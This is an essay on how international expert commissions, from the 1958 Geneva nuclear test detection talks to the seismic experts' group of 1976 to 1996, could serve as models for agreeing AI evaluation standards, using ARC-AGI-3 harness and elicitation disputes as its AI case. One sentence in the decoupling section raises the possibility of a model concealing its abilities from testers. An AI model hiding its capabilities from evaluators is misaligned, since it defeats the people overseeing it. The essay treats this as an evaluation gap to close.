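# International expert commissions with fixed study mandates for agreeing AI evaluation standards

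## What these commissions are and what agreeing an evaluation standard involves

An expert commission is a group of specialists that governments or an international body appoint to answer a defined question and report back. Governments have used such groups since the 1950s, usually when they distrusted one another or did not yet know what to require. They have asked experts whether instruments could tell an underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake, and whether anyone could check compliance with a ban on biological weapons. A commission's mandate is the written text that sets its question, members, decision rule, deadline and receiving body, which is the government, conference or regulator that receives the report and can act on it.

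Artificial intelligence raises the same kind of question. Governments want to base rules on what AI systems can do, so they depend on evaluations, which are tests of what a system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. But two competent testers can honestly report very different scores for the same model, so a rule that takes effect at a given score has no fixed meaning until governments agree on how testers should obtain that score. An evaluation standard is an agreement on one way to run, score and report an evaluation so that different testers' results are comparable.

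No group of governments appears to have set up a commission solely to agree AI evaluation standards by a fixed date. Older commissions dealt with other technologies, and some AI bodies partly resemble those commissions.

### One model, two scores

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is an unusually well documented case of the problem. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions in AI reasoning, released it in March 2026. Each test environment is a small turn-based game on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The model gets no instructions and isn't told the goal, so it has to work out both by acting. At release, the leading models could barely play. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports scores of 0.50% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 0.20% for OpenAI's GPT 5.4.

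By July OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the harness, the software that passes the test to the model and carries its moves back. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, using two settings that it also uses in its own products. This raised the same model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

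The foundation had said in March that its official leaderboard would use no harness built for the test, because a general intelligence should not need one. By September it was publishing two scores, one from its standard harness and one from a "provider adapter". The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapter lets a model use the memory features that its developer designed for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% in November. It also gives the standard score for Claude Fable 5.2 and both scores for Gemini 4 Argon.

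| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (setup not named) |

The last figure comes from ARC Prize's results table, which lists one number per model without naming the setup. For the other three models, that number matches the adapter score, so Fable's is probably an adapter score too. If so, the ranking depends on the setup, with Anthropic's model ahead on the standard harness and OpenAI's ahead with adapters. Companies and the governments that host them therefore have a stake in the choice of setup, even though it seems technical.

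The two columns differ in elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and effort that a tester uses to bring out a model's full ability. Elicitation can affect the score more than anything else in the test. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% inside the adapter, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort on the standard harness. Which column to use depends on the purpose. The standard harness is better for comparing companies on equal terms, but the adapter figure looks more relevant to a safety rule, because someone misusing a model would be unlikely to choose settings that make it forget.

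The benchmark also became too easy very quickly. The first version, ARC-AGI-1, separated strong systems from weak ones from 2019 to 2024. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists a best score of 3% on the second version in May 2025; by July 2026 the best score was above 92%. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% in less than six months, and the foundation plans a successor for early 2027. A commission with a one-year mandate that chose its test in the first month could easily deliver a test that every leading model passes. It would do better to agree how to build, renew and retire tests, and leave the individual test items to someone who can replace them.

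### What a standard has to settle

Testers first have to know which property they are measuring. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns an unfamiliar game, and the foundation behind it said from the start that a perfect score would not prove human-level general intelligence. Governments mostly care about outcomes further removed from the test, such as whether a model would help an attacker or fail in a hospital. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the finding that current tests often fail to predict real-world performance, either because scores are inflated or because test conditions differ from real ones. Two governments could therefore agree on every detail of a test procedure and still get a score unrelated to anything they want to regulate.

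Agreeing a standard also means agreeing on the test items and how secret to keep them. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public environments, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for its competition. The public ones are easier, which is probably why GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the semi-private set with the same official harness. Secrecy helps keep test items out of training data. The foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 used the colour code of the earlier ARC tests in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it, which suggests that its training data included a good deal of ARC material. Secrecy is harder for governments than for a foundation, because a state that distrusts the keeper of the items will want to inspect them, and inspection could leak them.

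The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, thinks it is fair to elicit a model's performance with general settings open to all of a company's customers, but not with a harness made for the benchmark. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but accepted this so long as testers report settings and cost. That is workable for a leaderboard, but a regulator would also have to specify how much effort testers must put into elicitation, since a tester who stops early will understate what the model on the market can do.

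Scoring looks like the easy part, and here too small choices move the result. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions $a$ that the model needs on a level with a human baseline $h$, roughly the median count among people who finished the level:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Each level's score is based on the square of the ratio of human actions to model actions, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the human earns 25% for the level, where a plain ratio would give 50%. Later levels carry more weight, and the final score is the average over all environments. The paper's text caps a level's score at 115%, but its printed formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows 132%. A model that plays the first four of five levels at 80% of human efficiency and exceeds the cap on the fifth would score 81% for that environment under the text and 87% under the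 formula. "Humans can solve 100%" means that at least two of the ten people who tried each environment finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% under the same scoring rule.

A standard should state how uncertain a score is, which published scores often leave out. *ARC-AGI-2* treats scores below 5% on its benchmark as noise. ARC-AGI-3 has 55 environments, each worth 1.8 percentage points of the total, so the gap between 97.7% and 100% is little more than one environment. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort but 17.5% with low effort. The difference may come from the model itself or from chance variation between runs, and one score per setting isn't enough to tell which.

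Other people can interpret a test score only if the testers disclose enough about how they produced it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% as if both came from the same test. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. But disclosing everything could help attackers. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which summarises the work of the AI institutes of nine countries and the EU, describes a Canadian proposal to combine openness about purpose and method with "selective disclosure". Evaluators would withhold items that could help an attacker, such as biological or cyber test data.

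Last, the parties have to agree on who may run the test. Anyone can play the public ARC-AGI-3 games and post a result, but the foundation does not verify those results by default, and only it conducts the official runs. It still needed OpenAI's advice on how to test OpenAI's models, and the adapter preserves reasoning that the tester cannot read. A foundation can accept this dependence, but it would be a bigger problem for a government testing a rival country's model, because the government would rely on the developer for the settings that decide the score.

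### A measurement is not a threshold

A threshold is a measured level at which some action becomes compulsory. Agreeing a threshold is a separate task from agreeing how to measure. States can use the same method to measure alcohol in a driver's blood and still set different legal limits, because the limit depends on how much risk each state will accept and what it wants to happen when a driver reaches that limit.

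AI companies already set thresholds for themselves. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, and that only Astra reaches "High" for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz, who reviews such documents closely, doubted that the models deserved "Critical" in biology but was not confident about it. Better measurement would reduce this doubt but not remove it, because part of it is about where the threshold should be.

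The two tasks interact. Suppose governments agreed to require extra safeguards for any model scoring above 75% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 Astra would need them if it were tested with the adapter, but not if it were tested on the standard harness. A negotiator who knows this can contest the threshold by arguing about the harness, so governments may take an unusual interest in what their experts believe is only a discussion of method.

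### Mandates and deadlines

In November 2023 the UK government, with the support of 28 countries and the EU, commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes its terms, which show how the parts of a mandate work. The report was to cover the risks of general-purpose systems but not their benefits. Thirty nations, the EU and the UN sent representatives to an advisory panel, but the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had full editorial control. Ireland's representative found the tone too negative, which led to a brief published dissent. Under a consensus rule, where any participant's objection blocks approval, the same complaint could have held up the text.

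The first mandate ran for one year, with an interim version for a summit in Seoul and the final one for a summit in Paris. A fixed deadline gives ministers an answer before they meet. It also limits what governments have committed to, and Pouget and colleagues read the short term as an implicit admission that later editions might need a different form. Less creditably, a government under pressure to act can use the mandate to postpone action by replying that the experts have not finished. The text of a mandate rarely reveals the motive, so what governments did when the report arrived is better evidence.

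A commission that works quickly gives up some political weight. Representatives of 195 governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries line by line, and Pouget and colleagues credit this with carrying the panel's findings into national policy. But the process takes five to seven years, while the AI benchmark ARC-AGI-3 lasted six months.

### Four kinds of body, and the steps of adoption

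The UK-led project was an assessment body. It summarised the state of knowledge and set no requirements. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is permanent and uses a set procedure to publish technical standards, which companies may follow voluntarily and laws may later cite. Members of a negotiating group speak for their governments and bargain over commitments. An expert commission studies one question, recommends an answer and dissolves. In practice these categories overlap, mostly because government-appointed experts may arrive with instructions.

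A commission's recommendation is not binding, so its worth depends on adoption, meaning what governments do with it. The receiving body may only take note of the report. It may also use the report as a basis for negotiation, then write the result into a treaty, law or regulation, and finally apply it, with someone running the tests and acting on the scores. Many reports are only noted, for reasons that have as much to do with the receiving body as with the science.

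Among the AI cases, the network of government institutes is the closest in subject, because its members run joint tests and have agreed guidance on elicitation and comparability. However, it has no end date. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI had experts, a deadline and a regulator ready to use the result, but it covered a single jurisdiction. The UN's advisory body on AI had a fixed term but a far broader question. The UN scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report provide assessments, and dealings between the United States and China on testing are primarily diplomacy.

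Expert groups outside general-purpose AI fit the definition better. The groups on driverless vehicles agreed a test method, though inside a permanent UN forum. The UN groups on cyber security and autonomous weapons had proper mandates but debated conduct and law more than measurement. The seismic experts who prepared the nuclear test ban worked directly on measurement, but they did so for twenty years, which is long for a fixed mandate. Three cases meet the strict definition, with appointed experts, a technical question, an end date and governments waiting for the answer: the Geneva conference on detecting nuclear tests in the summer of 1958, the nuclear fuel study of 1977 to 1980, and the biological weapons study of 1992 to 1993.

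## The 1958 Geneva conference on detecting nuclear tests

In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries spent seven weeks in Geneva working out how to police a ban on nuclear weapon tests. They agreed on a report, and the nuclear powers opened treaty talks based on it ten weeks later, but by then the United States had collected the data that would undermine the report.

### The deadlock and the offer of technical talks

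From 1946 American negotiators wanted to settle inspection first, because they held that an arms agreement was worthless without a working system of inspection. Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the weapons first and work out control afterwards. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes how both sides took up a test ban in 1957 as a manageable first step, but then repeated the argument over whether control or the ban should come first. The Americans suggested that scientists from East and West should design the control system. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, refused because he thought the idea was a way of delaying a ban and that technical experts could not solve a political problem.

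On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States was about to start one. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, publicly conceded that the Soviet Union had won a propaganda victory. President Eisenhower replied by offering technical talks again. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein 1966), which draws on interviews with Eisenhower and most of the American scientists involved, shows how little planning lay behind the offer. Dulles thought Soviet acceptance extremely unlikely. State Department officials drafted the decisive letter of 28 April without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, both of which opposed a separate test ban. The officials' immediate aim was to blunt the Soviet propaganda while the American tests went ahead. Khrushchev accepted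 on 9 May. This surprised most officials in Washington, who had no agreed plan for what to do next.

The two leaders fixed the mandate in an exchange of letters. The experts would study methods of detecting violations of a possible test ban, and governments would decide whether to have one. One panel had specialists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada, and the other had specialists from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. The panels had equal standing, so an agreed report needed the consent of both. The Soviet government insisted that agreement among the experts would oblige everyone to stop testing. The American government rejected this, and the governments never settled the dispute.

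According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Dulles told the American experts in June that their task was purely technical and that officials in Washington, not the experts, would decide whether a system of a given capability was good enough. Separating measurement from thresholds in this way is desirable, but it works only if somebody sets the threshold. No system could detect every explosion, so somebody had to decide the largest test the United States could tolerate missing. Various scientists urged the administration to choose a figure, but it sent the delegation to Geneva without one.

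The administration had not given detection much thought. When the physicist Hans Bethe presented his panel's review of a test ban to the National Security Council that spring, the council spent about forty minutes on the military balance and five on detection. The panel had no seismologist, although underground tests were the hardest to detect.

### Agreeing the methods one by one

The conference opened on 1 July with an argument about the agenda. The Soviet delegation wanted everyone to accept in advance that a successful conference would lead to an end of testing. It dropped the demand after asking for a day's delay, apparently to get instructions. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which Scoville wrote for restricted circulation in the US government, describes the bargaining that followed. Scoville worked for the CIA and took the Western side throughout, but his readers would not have welcomed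 flattery of the Soviet Union, which makes the credit he gives it somewhat more believable.

The experts took the detection methods in turn and wrote a short text on each. Their discussion of sound waves was one of the conference's clearest cases of data settling a dispute. The Soviet scientists presented detection ranges calculated from theory. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real explosions and found that the ranges would be much shorter in practice. After some discussion, the Soviet side accepted the Western text with minor changes.

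Agreement on radioactive debris was harder to reach because the best way of collecting it involved aircraft. Debris is the only conclusive proof that an explosion was nuclear. An aircraft can sample it two to five days after a test, while a ground station may have to wait five to twenty days for fallout. Western scientists also cited two small explosions in Nevada that aircraft had detected and ground stations had missed. The Soviet scientists maintained that ground stations were enough, but never produced data to support this. Scoville attributes their resistance to fear of aerial spying. They gave way after several weeks, on terms that addressed that fear. Each country would use its own aircraft over its own territory, on routes fixed in advance, with foreign observers on board. The data had been available for weeks, so this looks like a political concession.

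The Soviet scientists' strongest technical case concerned radio signals. A nuclear explosion above ground emits a radio pulse, but so does lightning, and they argued that machines could learn to tell the two apart. Western scientists replied that a violator could shield the bomb and suppress the pulse. Their first example was a successful shielding test, but the American who cited it had to admit under questioning that the bomb had been under 75 feet of earth.

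Seismic waves mattered most because they are the only way to detect a deep underground explosion from a distance. The difficulty is telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every seismometer is a push, whereas an earthquake usually pushes towards some stations and pulls away from others. The experts decided that they needed a clear reading of this "first motion" from at least five stations. When the signal is weak, background noise can hide the small first push, so the pull that follows looks like the start.

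The experts had evidence from only one explosion on how strong the seismic signal from an underground test would be. The United States had fired the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test under the Nevada desert in September 1957, mainly to find out whether it could test without fallout. Some seismic stations within about 650 miles detected it, but only two farther away did. The more distant of these, near Fairbanks in Alaska, recorded a trace so faint that an observer might not have noticed it without the advance announcement. The experts had to use this one test to estimate the signal from explosions of other sizes, in other kinds of rock, anywhere in the world.

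The two accounts of how they reached agreement differ. Scoville writes that the Rainier data gradually convinced the Soviet scientists that identification was difficult, and that they then accepted the Western conclusions. Jacobson and Stein describe a compromise that was considerably more optimistic than the original American presentation, though still consistent with the Rainier data. Both sides probably changed their positions. If so, they agreed partly because the data persuaded the Soviet scientists and partly because they wanted an agreed text.

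The experts had no data from tests at very high altitudes, but they still argued about how to detect them. The Soviet side favoured satellites, while the Western side also wanted instruments that would watch the upper atmosphere. Participants expected a Saturday meeting to tidy up the wording to last a few minutes, but it took more than ten hours. The Western delegation then gave way, and the conference recommended no method for high altitudes. Jacobson and Stein point out that the experts were willing to make recommendations based on a single explosion, but not where they had none to go on.

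The experts agreed on the equipment with little trouble. At Soviet insistence, every land station would carry all four kinds of instrument, for detecting sound, seismic waves, radio signals and debris. Each station would need about thirty specialists.

### From 650 stations to 170

The experts then had to combine the methods into one worldwide system. Yevgeny Fedorov, the geophysicist who led the Soviet delegation, proposed 100 to 110 stations, with existing national seismic stations to fill the gaps. Western scientists would not rely on stations that a suspect country ran by itself, because its staff could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching some wires to reverse the recorded first motion. The Western scientists calculated that Fedorov's network alone would identify 5% of one-kiloton underground explosions, 50% of five-kiloton explosions and 90% of twenty-kiloton explosions.

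Two young American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, instead started with a target of identifying 90% of one-kiloton underground explosions. They required a readable first motion at five stations and concluded that this would take about 650 stations. Fedorov made clear that his government would never accept so many.

On 5 August William Penney, the leading British scientist, presented a third design with about 170 land stations. It aimed for good identification of explosions of five kilotons or more and accepted that the system would identify few of one kiloton. The number of stations fell by almost three-quarters only because the Western side had relaxed the requirement. By Soviet calculations a five-kiloton system needed only 130 stations, but the Soviet delegation accepted the Western figure shortly before the conference ended. The final text called for 160 to 170 land stations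 and about ten ships.

Scoville considers the Soviet acceptance of that number a political concession, since it would have put 15 to 20 foreign-monitored posts on Soviet territory. The experts estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would look like explosions of five kilotons or more, and he sees another political concession in the Soviet delegation's agreement that the control organisation could send inspection teams to those sites. Many of the Americans had arrived believing that the Soviet Union meant to cheat. Scoville left thinking otherwise, partly because the Soviet scientists had pressed for a system sensitive enough to detect one kiloton, when a government planning secret tests would have preferred a less sensitive one.

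James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who led the Western panel, saw what was happening to the threshold and suggested a report that listed all three designs with their capabilities, so that governments could choose. Fedorov would accept only one design. During a six-day gap between formal meetings, Fisk tried to find out from Washington whether a five-kiloton system carried an acceptable risk, but got no assurance. On 11 August the two sides settled on the Penney design, so the scientists made the choice that Dulles had reserved for governments.

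### An agreed report with no way to revise it

One day after the conference closed, Eisenhower called the report's finding "a most important conclusion", especially because the Soviet experts shared it, and offered to negotiate a treaty based on the report. He also promised to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, provided that the Soviet Union did not resume testing. The station numbers in the report then stayed fixed for nearly three years.

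Meanwhile the United States was finishing Hardtack II, a test series that included several underground explosions. The last of them, Blanca, took place on 30 October, the day before the treaty talks opened. Blanca yielded about 20 kilotons, and another test, Logan, yielded 5. Seismologists had calculated Rainier's magnitude by averaging readings from seven nearby stations, leaving out three at similar distances that had recorded nothing. More stations recorded Blanca and Logan than had recorded Rainier, and the comparison showed that the seven stations tended to read high. The seismologists lowered Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. They also concluded that a first motion had to be three times as strong as the background noise for a reliable reading, rather than twice as strong, as the Geneva experts had assumed.

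The correction of 0.19 was well within the 0.4 margin of error for Rainier's magnitude, and the scientists who made the first analysis thought it fell within experimental error. Even so, a system that the experts had designed for five kilotons now looked adequate only for about twenty. A review panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner estimated that 1,500 earthquakes a year, instead of 20 to 100, would be indistinguishable from explosions of five kilotons or more. Giving each station 100 seismometers instead of ten, and using other clues besides first motion, would reduce that number to 300.

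American diplomats gave the new findings to the Soviet delegation on 5 January 1959 but did not propose how to deal with them. The Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, refused to reopen the report. He argued that new information could always turn up, that political negotiations needed a fixed basis, and that the control organisation could deal with the data once it was set up. The Americans could hardly have kept the findings to themselves, since much of the seismic data was public and opponents of a ban would have leaked the rest. Both positions were reasonable, and the mandate provided no way to choose between them because nobody had agreed what to do if the evidence changed.

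In March 1959 the negotiators added a clause to the draft treaty requiring a review of the control system two years after the treaty came into force. A review that late could not help them agree on the treaty. An AI commission would need a review procedure that worked during the negotiations. Problems with the Geneva report emerged within five months, and AI tests such as ARC-AGI-3 have gone out of date about as quickly.

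A second problem was theoretical. The physicist Edward Teller, the best-known opponent of a test ban, had asked colleagues to look for ways to evade the Geneva system. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion might look like a one-kiloton explosion. Bethe had presented a paper at Geneva arguing that such muffling, known as decoupling, would not work. He favoured a ban, but he accepted Latter's argument when he saw it in January 1959.

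It was unclear whether a violator could dig such a hole in secret. Muffling a ten-kiloton explosion by the full factor would require a spherical cavity 360 feet across and 3,000 feet underground. Even so, the theory changed the question for a treaty, because the Geneva experts had mostly asked how well instruments could detect an ordinary test and had spent little time on how a determined violator might hide one. Testers of AI systems leave a similar gap if they measure what a model does under normal conditions and assume that nobody is trying to conceal its abilities.

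### Technical Working Group 2

The Soviet Union agreed to another meeting of experts in November 1959. The diplomats took three weeks to write the terms of reference, and succeeded only by leaving out any mention of the new seismic data. The Americans read the text as allowing the experts to discuss the data, while the Soviet government read it as a request for criteria to decide which suspicious events deserved an inspection. Technical Working Group 2 met from 25 November to 18 December, again under Fisk and Fedorov, and spent much of that time arguing about its mandate.

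Jacobson and Stein infer from the Soviet scientists' conduct that the scientists had instructions to accept nothing that made detection look harder than it had in 1958. Barth found no sign in the verbatim records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. He also found no instruction to the Americans to disagree. The American scientists had seen what became of the first report and were well aware of the harm a careless sentence could do, so they interpreted the data as cautiously as they could.

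The two sides also disagreed about the choice of instrument. The Soviet scientists dismissed the Hardtack II data because the Americans had used a seismograph that did not match the 1958 specification. In the second week, the two sides discovered that the English and Russian versions of the 1958 report differed on this point, so each delegation believed it had agreed to the kind of instrument it already used. The Americans quickly built a seismograph to the Soviet reading of the text and installed it in Oklahoma next to one of their own type. When a small earthquake occurred within eight hours, the American type showed the first motion much more clearly, but the Soviet scientists still rejected the data.

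They eventually accepted Latter's decoupling theory in principle but denied that it would work in practice. There was very little evidence either way at that point. The first explosion in an American programme to test the theory took place on 17 December, the day before the meeting ended.

### Two lines through the same explosions

The central disagreement was about how strongly the ground shakes for a given yield. Seismologists express the strength of the shaking as a magnitude $M$, on a scale where each whole step means a tenfold increase in the size of the waves. For a yield of $Y$ kilotons, Barth gives the two sides' formulas as:

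$$M_{\text{US}} = 3.65 + \log_{10} Y \qquad\qquad M_{\text{Soviet}} = 4.2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\log_{10} Y$$

For one kiloton the logarithm is zero, so each formula equals its constant. For five kilotons the logarithm is 0.70, which adds 0.70 to the American figure and 0.47 to the Soviet one.

| Yield | US magnitude | Soviet magnitude | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 0.55 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 0.32 |

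The two lines meet at about 45 kilotons, well above any explosion in the data. The disagreement was therefore largest for small explosions, which a violator would be most likely to try.

The two sides' lines differed because they used different data. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko left out two Californian stations whose readings were unusually low. He also excluded every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, arguing that readings at that distance were unreliable. For Blanca this gave an average magnitude of 5.1, compared with the American 4.8. The Soviet side then fitted its line without the smaller explosions. John Tukey, a mathematician on the American team, said that almost any other statistician would find the procedure very peculiar. The Americans used all the readings, which was easier to defend but did not settle whether some stations were systematically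 wrong. The two sides also disagreed about which of several magnitude scales to use, and Fedorov complained that the discussion was turning into "horse-trading".

Half a unit of magnitude matters because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. As a rule of thumb, there are about ten times as many for each whole step down the scale. If a one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 3.65 instead of 4.20, it has to be picked out from roughly $10^{0.55}$, or 3.5, times as many earthquakes of at least that size. The American seismologists estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide reach the lower magnitude. Dividing by 3.5 gives about 7,000, close to the 7,400 that the Soviet side first proposed. The rule also gives a number close to the 1958 figure of 10,000 when Rainier's old magnitude of 4.25 is scaled down to one kiloton on the American line.

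In their final report, however, the Soviet scientists lowered their estimate to 3,000, about an eighth of the American number. The two lines explain a factor of 3.5, and the remaining factor of about 2.4 presumably comes from a lower estimate of how common small earthquakes are.

 

Nobody knew that frequency well. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist on the American team, told Congress a few months later that good records of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand. He said the uncertainty in extending those records to the whole world was larger than the change the Hardtack II data had made. Both estimates, 25,000 and 3,000, were therefore much less certain than they looked.

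The group finished with one agreed annex, on possible improvements to instruments and techniques, and three separate national statements. Barth concludes that each scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a test ban. The British statement complicates this slightly, because it generally supported the American conclusions but differed on magnitude and the number of comparable earthquakes.

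### The treaty without underground tests

The diplomats kept negotiating for three more years. For a time the Western powers proposed banning only underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. This avoided naming a yield, but the two sides still disagreed about what yield the threshold represented. On the American line relating magnitude to yield, 4.75 corresponds to about 13 kilotons, and on the Soviet line to about 7.

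After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, both governments tried harder to reach an agreement. The treaty that they and Britain signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests and set up no international control stations, so nobody ever built the Geneva network. Research on the seismic problem continued with far more money, and another group of seismic experts began working on the problem in 1976.

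Scholars differ on how far the experts failed. The political scientist Robert Gilpin argued that the American scientists, who lacked political guidance, made several regrettable errors in 1958. They endorsed a single system and precise figures that rested on one underground explosion. They could have held out for Fisk's proposal to list three systems, which would have left governments more room. But Jacobson and Stein, writing after further experiments, no longer thought that the 1958 report had been too optimistic about detection. They judged that the technical work was probably as good as the knowledge of the time allowed.

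They put more of the blame on the task, and the evidence mostly supports them. Earlier in 1959, many of the same governments' scientists had met as Technical Working Group 1, with the narrow assignment of designing a system to detect tests at high altitudes and in outer space. The group worded its report more carefully, recommended alternative systems and reached agreement. Technical Working Group 2 had to resolve a dispute over how much risk the United States would accept and how far the Soviet Union would open its territory. Better seismology could have narrowed the range of 3,000 to 25,000 earthquakes, but both governments would still have had to decide how many unexplained ones to tolerate.

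## The seismic experts who prepared the nuclear test ban, 1976 to 1996

The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, so a complete ban would need a reliable way to detect them. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of experts to work on that problem, although nobody was negotiating a complete test ban at the time. The group lasted twenty years and organised three worldwide trials of a monitoring system. When governments negotiated a ban from 1994 to 1996, they based the seismic part of its monitoring network on the group's work.

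### A standing group instead of occasional meetings

Governments had been sending seismologists to the Geneva conference for one-off meetings. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes how Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, left one of these meetings in July 1973 convinced that they would never lead to anything concrete. The two wanted a continuous process with a clear mandate from governments. Sweden submitted a proposal in March 1976 that included an example of a possible network, and the conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July.

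According to Console, the group's task was to "specify the characteristics of an international monitoring system". The system would have a worldwide network of existing and planned seismic stations, links for sending their data, and centres that would use the data to detect, locate and identify events. The group also had to consider what the centres would cost.

The terms of reference that the conference adopted in 1979 concern measures that "might be established in the future" under a treaty banning nuclear tests. The Conference on Disarmament (1984) printed them in full with the group's third report. They don't cover whether there should be a treaty, how small an explosion the system would have to detect, or who would decide that a suspicious signal came from a bomb. The 1958 experts had ended up choosing a threshold because their governments had not. The new group calculated what various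 networks could detect, but nobody required it to declare a network good enough.

The United States attended the first session in August 1976. The Soviet Union and Britain missed it but had joined by the following summer. In all, 21 members of the conference and six invited countries took part in at least one of the first four sessions.

Most of what is known about how the group worked comes from its members, who had reason to think well of it. The fullest account is *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna. All three worked at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic institute, and Frode Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary for its whole existence. They describe an informal process in which experts wrote papers, alone or together, and the secretary combined them into a draft.

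From the early 1980s, five study groups prepared the material, each under two convenors. In three groups, one convenor came from a NATO country and the other from the Soviet bloc. The experts adopted the 1984 report unanimously, but they sought consensus only on the main text and the appendices that held recommendations and instructions. Other appendices summarised national research and reflected each country's own views. A country could therefore record a disputed finding without blocking agreement on a procedure.

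### Signal measurements and full waveforms

The group's first report, in March 1978, proposed a network of more than 50 stations. The stations would send data over the World Meteorological Organization's weather telecommunication system, and international centres would process the data.

Each station would supply two kinds of data. Level I data were measurements that an analyst read off the seismogram, such as a signal's arrival time, amplitude and dominant frequency. Analysts would take eight measurements for a weak signal and 52 for a strong one. Level II data were mainly waveforms, the full record of how the ground moved. Stations would send Level I data routinely, but Level II data only when a government asked about a particular event.

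This division suited the technology of the time, because stations sent their bulletins by telex and a waveform took up far more capacity than a few measurements. But a government that received only measurements had to trust that a foreign analyst had read the trace correctly, whereas its own seismologists could remeasure a waveform. In AI testing, a published score resembles Level I data and the full transcript of a model's answers resembles Level II.

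The first mandate ran for twenty months. In May 1978 the conference gave the group another, to study the principles of a possible worldwide trial, and the second report followed in July 1979. The conference then asked for detailed instructions for the trial and more work on the system itself. This third mandate had no end date, and the group was still working under it in 1991. The group therefore worked under short, renewable mandates for only its first three years. After that, the conference kept regular control by approving each session in advance and receiving a progress report afterwards.

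The experts did not finish their third report until March 1984. By then, experts from 30 countries had reviewed more than 200 national papers but had made little progress on some basic problems. Stations still used many different instruments, and most of the good stations were in the northern hemisphere. As a temporary measure, the experts suggested describing non-standard instruments in a standard way. For measuring amplitudes, they recommended rules that the international association of seismologists had already adopted in 1979. In 1959, Soviet and American scientists had been unable to agree even on which magnitude scale to use.

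The experts also admitted that their estimates of a network's capability depended on the noise at each station, the strength of signals and the reliability of communications, and that nobody had complete data on these. They concluded that only a full-scale trial would show how well the system worked, and repeated the request for one that they had first made in 1978.

### The 1984 test and the Soviet change of position

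The trial that followed was narrower than the group had asked for, because the stations exchanged only Level I data. It ran from 15 October to 14 December 1984, with 75 stations in 37 countries and data centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. The first twelve days were for getting the communications to work.

During the test, the weather services' network carried the data without distortion in many parts of the world, and most of the group's procedures worked. Ringdal and colleagues write that the test also showed a need for better equipment and more standardisation.

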